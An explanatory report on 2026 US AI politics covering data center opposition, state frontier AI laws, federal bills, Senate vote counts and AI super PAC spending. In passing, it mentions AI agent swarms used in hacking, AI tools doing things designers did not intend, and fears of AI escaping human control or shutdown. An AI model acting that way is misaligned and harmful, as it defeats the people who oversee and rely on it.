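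By summer the idea had reached the party's mainstream. Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's one-year pause in July. In August, primary voters in Michigan and Kansas chose progressives who wanted tough limits on data centers, according to *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries* (Cama and Crampton, 2026). Opponents of data centers also won Michigan primaries for the state legislature and attorney general, according to *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* (Perkins, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, who had campaigned on strict conditions for new data centers, won Michigan's Senate nomination and then the seat.

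The centrist group Third Way reported that non-incumbents endorsed only by left-wing groups won 22 of 49 House primaries, while candidates with center-left endorsements won 90 percent of theirs (Data Hub and Holtz, 2026, *The Center-Left Outperformed Progressives in House Primaries*). The comparison is a little unfair because the left's candidates were often running against incumbents, who are hard to beat. But the left's 22 nominees were in districts that Kamala Harris had carried by an average of 26 points, so their wins are weak evidence about swing districts. *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (Moore, 2026) described the same pattern, with progressives winning safe seats and moderates winning competitive ones.

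### California and New York regulate themselves

Democrats hold large majorities in California's legislature, so the fight over Wiener's SB 1047 was mostly among Democrats. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

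Wiener had already made concessions, several at Anthropic's request. He dropped plans for a new state agency, removed criminal penalties, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill, as did eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren and Khanna, who asked Newsom to veto it. They thought the bill focused on speculative dangers and would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer might reasonably hesitate to release such a model if the state could hold the developer responsible for what strangers did with it.

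Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because a smaller model might be just as dangerous, especially if someone used it to make critical decisions. His point about size is fair, but it would justify covering more models. The law he signed a year later also applied only to the largest models.

That law was Wiener's SB 53, based partly on advice from experts Newsom had appointed. It requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Wiener gave up the general duty to prevent harm and the shutdown requirement. He also dropped outside audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies satisfy California by following federal or European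 rules instead.

SB 53 is a large retreat from SB 1047 because a company with a weak plan can comply by publishing it honestly and following it. Still, employees and prosecutors can compare a published plan with the company's behavior.

New York's RAISE Act lost some of the same provisions. Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025, over objections from technology companies and investors. Their version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

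That December, Hochul proposed replacing most of the text. The Nation (2025) quoted a report that the new language was based on what technology companies wanted, and that some of the same interests had recently held fundraisers for her. The timing looks bad, but she also had a respectable reason to copy much of SB 53. Trump was preparing his order against state AI laws, and similar laws in the two states would make it harder for companies to complain about a patchwork.

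Bores and Gounardes won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill that month. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a state office to oversee them. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the fines. By then Bores was running for Congress, and an industry-funded super PAC had in November named him its first target.

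| Bill | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | 72 hours | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Don't release a model that creates an unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million |
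| RAISE Act, as signed | Publish and follow a safety plan | 72 hours | $1 million |

Illinois has since revived Wiener's abandoned idea of independent audits. In July 2026 its Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, signed the first state law to require them annually for large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Does fighting AI companies win votes?

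Democrats who want the party to be more aggressive on AI think the issue could help them win back workers, because voters expect the party to defend ordinary people against big corporations. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, who all favored this approach. He cited a poll in which 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage technology companies and AI. Some of the five feared that a Republican such as Hawley would claim the issue first. They weren't neutral, since one had advised Bores and another had worked for Sanders, but voters' distrust of both parties does give Democrats a real opportunity.

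Other Democrats fear looking hostile to growth. An unnamed House staffer told Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* that simply condemning data centers carried "equal political risk" and could make the party seem as one-sided as Republicans. Some also worry about losing more support in Silicon Valley. Riki Parikh, a lobbyist for AI safeguards who used to work for Warner, recommends Warner's approach. Warner's first reelection advertisement raised fears about AI and jobs but promised that innovation could still give everyone a fair chance.

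The November results are more encouraging for the first group. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in NBC's election-day survey, voters who called AI and data centers crucial or major to their choice preferred Democrats by 64 percent to 34. James Talarico, who accused his Republican opponent of "selling off Texas" to data centers, won the state's Senate race by 12 points. Sherrod Brown, who also campaigned against data centers, won in Ohio by 5, according to the returns in ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026).

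None of this shows that AI caused the victories, since Democrats were winning across the country and people who already vote Democratic are somewhat more worried about AI. But opposing data centers didn't prevent Democrats from winning in two states that Trump had carried.

A candidate can also oppose the companies without supporting a moratorium. Senate Democrats' plan to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity could appeal to both the electricians who build them and the neighbors who dislike them, while a moratorium forces the party to choose between the two groups.

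### Plans for January 2027

Democratic leaders had promised action before the election. On September 13 Jeffries said that Congress must "act urgently," according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). In a letter three days later, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). One of the four members who led the letter was Sam Liccardo, who had presented the New Democrats' innovation platform the year before, a sign that the centrists had become more worried too.

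The new House majority, however, will take up health care, the war with Iran and tariffs before AI, according to *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (Freking, 2026). Lieu promised that public hearings on AI and "reasonable guardrails," especially for data centers, would come later.

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes more specific plans. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models, and also wants a law making clear that companies can be responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Schumer's priority is to protect consumers from data centers' energy costs. El-Sayed campaigned for an independent agency with power over AI companies. Outside Congress, the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes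 a committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

Hearings are the easiest part, because committee chairs can compel witnesses to appear without help from the Senate or Trump. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which AI tools had done things their designers didn't intend. As chairs, they could subpoena companies that gave incomplete answers.

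Bills still need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature. Adam Green, whose Progressive Change Campaign Committee supports left-wing candidates, wants Democrats to abolish the filibuster, but Schumer wouldn't say whether he would try.

Green thinks it is "perfectly fine" if Trump blocks a united Democratic Congress, because voters would then have a clear choice in 2028. That strategy would let progressives write bills as strict as they like. Democrats who want a law sooner would have to offer Trump something, most likely limits on state laws, and they would face opposition from the unions and advocacy groups that attacked Trahan's draft. Waiting would be harmful if AI causes a disaster before 2029, but a weak national law could also be hard to replace.

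Committee control could also make the moratorium harder for leaders to avoid. Pallone, who proposed his own moratorium, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 17, Representative Jim McGovern spoke at a news conference outside the Capitol calling for a national halt.

### Likely presidential candidates

In late 2025, two governors of swing states were still openly courting the AI industry. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro promised to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy." Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer said that a data center project with OpenAI would create 2,500 union construction jobs and more than 450 permanent jobs on site, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*. Building unions like such projects for the construction jobs, but critics can point to how few jobs remain once construction ends. Ten months later, Michigan Democrats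 were nominating candidates who could be expected to oppose the project.

In December 2025, Ocasio-Cortez's spokesperson wouldn't say whether she supported a data center moratorium, but three months later she and Sanders proposed one. Khanna would probably offer voters a jobs program and a wealth tax instead. Pritzker can campaign on having signed a stricter AI safety law than Newsom did.

Newsom's biggest problem may be with labor. In October 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers. He later issued an executive order on AI and jobs, but labor groups complained that it only called for studying the effects on workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, said Khanna's plan was "way more developed and worker- and job-centered," according to Axios.

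Shapiro faces a similar test over self-driving trucks. The Teamsters want a human operator in every truck, and Pennsylvania's Democratic senator, John Fetterman, supports that demand. Shapiro's spokesperson declined to say whether the governor agreed.

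## When do Republicans and Democrats act together on AI?

The Teamsters have allies in both parties, including Fetterman and Hawley. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren also talk about technology companies in much the same way. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes them both warning that a few of these companies have too much economic and political power.

Republicans and Democrats can distrust the same companies and still want different laws. They have cooperated most easily in opposing data centers, where a town only has to reject a project. They have also passed a narrow federal law against sexual deepfakes, but by early December 2026 they had passed no federal law on the safety of frontier AI.

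### Data centers

Of the complaints about data centers, higher electricity bills affect the most people. A large data center may need new power lines and power stations, and utilities often spread those costs over all their customers. Grid operators also pay power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. If an operator expects demand to outgrow supply, the price of these commitments rises for everyone, including people who live far from any data center.

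The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the Mid-Atlantic grid, blamed data centers for 70 percent of a year's price increases, or $9.3 billion. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, estimates that this comes to $300 to $400 a year per household. That estimate is probably too high, because shops, offices and factories pay part of the $9.3 billion. Some analysts also blame PJM's forecasts of supply and demand, which have often been wrong, so customers can end up paying for data centers that are never built.

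Water is a more local problem. Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. Nationally they use much less water than farms do, but Tran reports that two-thirds of the data centers built or proposed since 2022 are in areas where water is already scarce. Neighbors also complain about noise from cooling systems and backup generators.

Secrecy makes people angrier about data centers. Companies often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials had discussed a planned data center for more than a year before residents found out.

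People can share these complaints without having an opinion about superintelligence or Trump. A conservative farmer may object to losing land and a climate activist may object to gas turbines, but both can vote against the same project. In Arizona, opponents have tried to overturn projects in both conservative Chandler and progressive Tucson.

Ballot measures let Republicans and Democrats act together without going through either party. The first referendum against data centers took place in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb where Trump supported a data center project. Voters approved restrictions on future data centers by about two to one, as Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*.

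On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes. Five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers altogether. One Wisconsin community voted to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

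The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review process for large projects by 325 to 105. The process would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings. It wouldn't have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already developing there, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The mayor, Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood wants another data center.

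Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 ballot measures, but these measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results may not reflect opinion in other towns. Some were also only advisory. The margins are better evidence of agreement between the parties. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Several got about 70 percent of the vote or more. Trump has carried Ohio three times, so those majorities almost certainly included many Republicans.

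Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures that Brookings cites. Some of these projects may still go ahead, either later or in towns with weaker opposition.

Agreement is harder to turn into law at the state level. Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium that would have lasted until November 2027, but the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Governors have to consider jobs and tax revenue for the whole state, while a town's voters can focus on a nearby project. Two Democrats, Mills's successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have called for a pause. Tom Leonard, a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, also proposed a one-year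 moratorium.

In Washington, the shared complaint has led to milder measures. Seven large developers signed a nonbinding compact with the White House, promising to pay the full cost of the new power they need. In September 2026, the House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs, although its leaders weren't willing to take up frontier AI. Republicans can support lower electricity bills for constituents much more easily than a national halt to construction.

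### Children and surveillance

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, whose talks on frontier AI stalled in 2026, had already written a technology law together. Their Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a victim reports it. Republican Maria Elvira Salazar and Democrat Madeleine Dean led the bill in the House. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

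The bill had several advantages besides Melania Trump's support. The harm was easy to define, many victims were schoolgirls, and an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the rules against platforms. Meta and Google also supported it. Digital-rights groups reasonably objected that platforms might delete lawful images rather than check each complaint within 48 hours, but few members of Congress wanted to vote against the bill for that reason.

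The Senate passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, sponsored by Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never held a vote on it. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care in how they designed their products for children. Such a broad duty leaves more for regulators to interpret. Some conservatives and some progressives wanted children to be safe but didn't trust the officials who might enforce the law. The conservatives feared that officials would use it to censor their speech, and the progressives feared that officials would use it against gay and transgender teenagers.

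Surveillance divides both parties. Police usually need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but government agencies can buy similar information from data brokers. AI makes these purchases more useful because it can search and connect more records, on millions of people, than any team of analysts could read. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. Its Senate sponsors were Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican.

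The House passed the bill in April 2024 by only 219 to 199, with many members of each party on both sides. Civil libertarians on the left and right supported it. Opponents, including the Biden administration, argued that it would deny American investigators information that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. The Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. The bill's supporters may face opposition from presidents of either party, because the president controls the agencies it would restrict.

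### Four proposals for frontier AI

Legislators' proposals range from an investigation to prison sentences. The table compares four of them, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main supporters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced models | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No Senate vote |
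| Thune-Klobuchar plan | Make developers test for, report and reduce catastrophic risks | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Stalled since September |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No vote in either chamber |
| Gallego committee | Investigate AI, with power to subpoena witnesses | Gallego (D) | Proposal to Senate leaders |

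The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set up a federal program to look for dangers such as loss of human control. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, or pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rule. In September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Their letter cited recent hacking by swarms of AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

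Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was already testing models informally and wanted "a little more process around it." The bill would be a bigger change than that suggests, because it would take away a company's right to refuse testing, as David Sacks had feared.

People who want federal testing also disagree about who should do it. The Energy Department has powerful computers, and its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets. Democratic representative Lori Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, because she wants the work "out in the open where the public can see it." Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require secrecy, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are doing the job well.

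A proposal from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would make developers of the most powerful AI models assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). It built on an AI accountability bill that the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the proposal the bill most likely to lead to action that year, but reported that negotiators disagreed about how far it should go.

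The word "prevent" is probably the hardest part. A company can satisfy a reporting rule by being honest about a danger. If it must also take reasonable precautions, a regulator or judge has to decide what is reasonable for a technology that even its developers don't fully understand. That gives Republicans who dislike regulation more to object to, but a plan without that requirement might be too weak for Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wasn't part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws in return for a weak federal standard. That fall she published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

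Sanders and Casar's ban would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to Basu (2026) in *Washington's AI paralysis*. The best argument for prison terms this long is that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might treat a fine as a business expense. But prosecutors would need a clear test of whether a model was superintelligent, preferably before a company finished training it. Republican leaders are unlikely to support the ban, since Speaker Mike Johnson has ruled out even a moratorium.

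Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants a bipartisan Senate select committee. It could gather evidence that is now spread among several committees and force executives to testify. Supporting it would be a much smaller step for Republicans than supporting a ban, and creating it doesn't require Trump's signature. But the committee would impose no safety rules on companies, and leaders could use it to delay a decision. Ted Lieu has privately suggested a similar House committee to Democratic leaders, who will have the votes to create one in January.

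Lieu also has a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would make companies build a "kill switch" into powerful models so that humans can shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order companies to use it. A kill switch is easier to explain to voters than a duty of care, but officials might not notice the danger in time, and the switch wouldn't help with copies that had already spread beyond the company's control.

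### The September 2026 warnings

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also called for slower development. Companies rarely ask for limits on their own most valuable products, so these warnings were harder to dismiss than those of activists.

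Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, made one of the clearest changes of position. He said that Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Michigan is a swing state where many voters disliked data centers, so he may also have seen an electoral advantage. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, so he won't have a vote in the new Senate.

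Trump's reply that AI's dangers were a "hoax" annoyed some of his usual Republican supporters. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to a summary in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Besides Thom Tillis, they included Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, who called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America." John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI might become something like an independent species and stop working for humans. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew also disagreed with the president on the record.

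Thune went a little further, saying of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). As majority leader, he could bring a bill to the Senate floor, but his deputy, John Barrasso, doubted that any proposal was ready for a vote. Republicans could reject the word "hoax" without committing to a bill, so the MS NOW interviews are better evidence that they were worried than that they would vote for legislation.

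Johnson moved less, accepting that there was something to discuss but not that Congress needed to act quickly. On September 13 he said he would call the House back "if we had the solution" and that he wanted a summit with Trump and the heads of the companies. Two days later he said the companies could police themselves. When MS NOW asked about the hoax remark, he defended Trump, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. The House then stayed away until after the election.

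His argument for self-regulation came from Sacks, who said that companies worried about the pace of AI could simply slow down. They can, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that don't, and the danger would remain if those rivals built the same systems. A law that covers every American developer would prevent those losses to domestic rivals, but it wouldn't stop developers abroad.

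Some Republicans distrusted the warnings about AI because they distrusted the companies. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), several dismissed the talk of apocalypse as a money grab. Distrust of big technology companies helps left and right work together against data centers, but it can keep them from cooperating when those companies ask for regulation. A Republican who thinks Anthropic is selfish may conclude that a bill Anthropic supports is a trick.

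The warnings did lead to more detailed bills. By December 4 there were three serious ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Hashim and colleagues, who favor strict rules, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. The Commerce Department's testing center could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

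Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations for testing.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although Trahan's June draft with Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden some. Obernolte isn't a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may have other reasons for not sponsoring it, but preempting state laws was the main thing the earlier draft offered Republicans who wanted fewer rules.

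### Votes in the new Congress

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then have at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to AP's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They had won 53 of the 100 Senate seats on election night, with some races undecided, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Senator Hickenlooper later wrote in a letter that the total could be 56. Both Senate figures include independents who sit with the Democrats.

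The table assumes 258 House seats and 56 Senate seats, that everyone votes, and that no Democrat breaks ranks.

| Step | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 218 votes; no Republicans needed | 51 votes; no Republicans needed |
| End a filibuster | Does not apply | 60 votes; 4 Republicans needed |
| Override a veto | 290 votes; 32 Republicans needed | 67 votes; 11 Republicans needed |

If Democrats end up with only 53 senators, they will need seven Republicans to end debate and 14 to override a veto.

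Republican senators Hawley, Thune, Cramer and Kennedy might vote with Democrats on an AI bill. All four took AI risks seriously in September and will still be in the Senate, while Tillis is retiring. With 56 Democrats, they would make exactly 60 votes. But Hawley wants mandatory testing, Thune was working on a plan with Cruz, and Cramer and Kennedy had only expressed concern. All 56 Democrats would also have to support the same bill, even though some want to stop building data centers and others want more of them.

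Overriding a veto would be much harder. Democrats would need about 18 percent of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators to vote openly against Trump. Congress sometimes produces majorities that large, as when it overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defense bill. But that bill paid the armed forces, and Republican leaders wanted to pass it, while they have no similar need to pass an AI safety law.

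Offering Trump limits on state AI laws might persuade him to sign the bill, but it would lose Democratic votes. If ten Democratic senators withdrew their support, the bill's supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate instead of four. The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws was easier because senators could remove it without agreeing on a replacement.

An AI disaster might give Republicans a reason to vote for rules they now think unnecessary. Solender notes that the last big run of bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, came after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. However, a law written in a hurry after a disaster could be a bad one.

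Without such a crisis, the two parties are most likely to pass something narrow that Trump can accept, as they did with the Take It Down Act. They could also attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, which is how the China hawks got their chip restrictions into the defense bill. Mandatory testing has a better chance than a ban on superintelligence, because the largest companies already let the government examine their models and Trump could present the law as an extension of his own policy, though he would still have to change his mind about making testing compulsory.

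## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Members of the new Congress who might vote for mandatory AI testing have to consider who will pay for advertisements against them in 2028. Much of that money would come from super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent more than $70 million on congressional races in 2026. Some wanted less regulation and others more, and the two largest networks each supported candidates from both parties.

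### Who paid, and for what

The crypto industry provided the model for the AI industry's election spending. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge sum for the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who favored rules the industry disliked, and spent on possible allies in both parties, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). When the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat that year, Fairshake took credit almost immediately, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Trump also won Ohio, so Brown might have lost anyway, but other politicians couldn't be sure.

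Leading the Future adopted the same plan in August 2025. Its biggest donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman with his wife, Anna. It wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. It has separate arms for Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission), so it can tailor its primary advertisements to each party's voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Texas congressional candidate, a "MAGA warrior."

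The Brockmans gave their own money to the network, though reporters often treat it as OpenAI's. By June 2026, OpenAI itself supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, is one of its leaders. It has an arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with Public First, at $40 million. Anthropic said it gave the first $20 million because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines," according to WYSU (2026).

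Anthropic prohibited recipients from spending its gifts on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic's gifts could still free up money for campaigns, because a nonprofit that receives millions for educating the public can spend more of its other donations on elections.

Both networks say they support guardrails. They differ mainly over how strict the rules should be and whether states should still be able to write their own. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future exists because Anthropic supported state AI laws. If so, each network formed in response to the other side's political activity.

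Two newer groups wanted people to vote with AI in mind. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls them AI populists because they attack the industry's power and try to make its donations embarrassing to accept.

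### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. The spending was punishment for the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), though Politico estimated about $12 million just after the vote. Bores's side, including allied groups, spent nearly $19 million, so the $27 million total in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) includes spending from outside the two main networks.

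Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher in a field of five. Leading the Future had beaten its target, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Unlike Bores, he supports a data center moratorium. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

Public First wanted to show that a politician could write a strict AI law and then win a seat in Congress with its help. But its candidate, a former AI engineer who would probably have written more bills, lost to Lasher. Lasher is likely to vote for frontier AI rules, but he would have been even if Public First had spent nothing. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you."

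The effect of the advertisements on the vote is also unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as his attackers, so their advertisements may have helped him as much as any backlash did. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

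Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," saying it had shown how much money AI safety advocates could raise. Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." By November, spending on Bores made up about two-fifths of what safety and populist super PACs had spent on the 2026 elections.

### Why the totals differ

Gage puts the total for AI super PACs at $72.3 million through November 6, with $27.9 million from the tech right and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups, based on a tracker run by Transformer. On November 5, Stan reported $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

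The smaller total is the later one, so spending between the two dates can't explain the difference. Both trackers also count the same type of spending, independent expenditures, which groups make to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with a campaign and report to the Federal Election Commission. Tech Influence Watch lists direct gifts to candidates separately, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*.

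Part of the gap probably arises because the trackers differ on which committees count as AI groups. White's list includes Abundant Future, a super PAC that raised $4 million to support Scott Wiener, according to Citation Needed, but a narrower list might leave it out. The trackers also disagree about individual races. For South Carolina's Senate race, Transformer's figure was $3.2 million, while White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) gives nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election together. That difference accounts for about $0.9 million of the $6.7 million gap.

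Larger totals include more than AI money spent on congressional races. The $250 million in White's title includes about $170 million from crypto. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but much of that money never went into congressional races.

The federal totals also leave out spending on state elections, such as Leading the Future's funding of a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Even the reported spending can be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

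### November's winners and losers

Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. That may be right, but the network also had reason to hold back because helping one party take a seat from the other makes enemies in the losing party. A primary in a safe seat avoids that problem and usually decides who goes to Congress.

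Fox News described this strategy in April, when Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three Republicans in contested primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. All three districts were considered reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates. One of those two, Aaron Flint, lost the Montana race to a Democrat in November.

In the general election, the network spent the most on backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

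The table covers the more closely watched races, with results from Gage and White. It omits most of the safe seats that Leading the Future's candidates won.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Jared Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First (supported) | Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |
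| Alliance for a Better Future (supported) | None | Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson and Roger Marshall lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | Jimmy Gomez lost | Jon Husted, Flint, Jay Feely and Buckhout lost |
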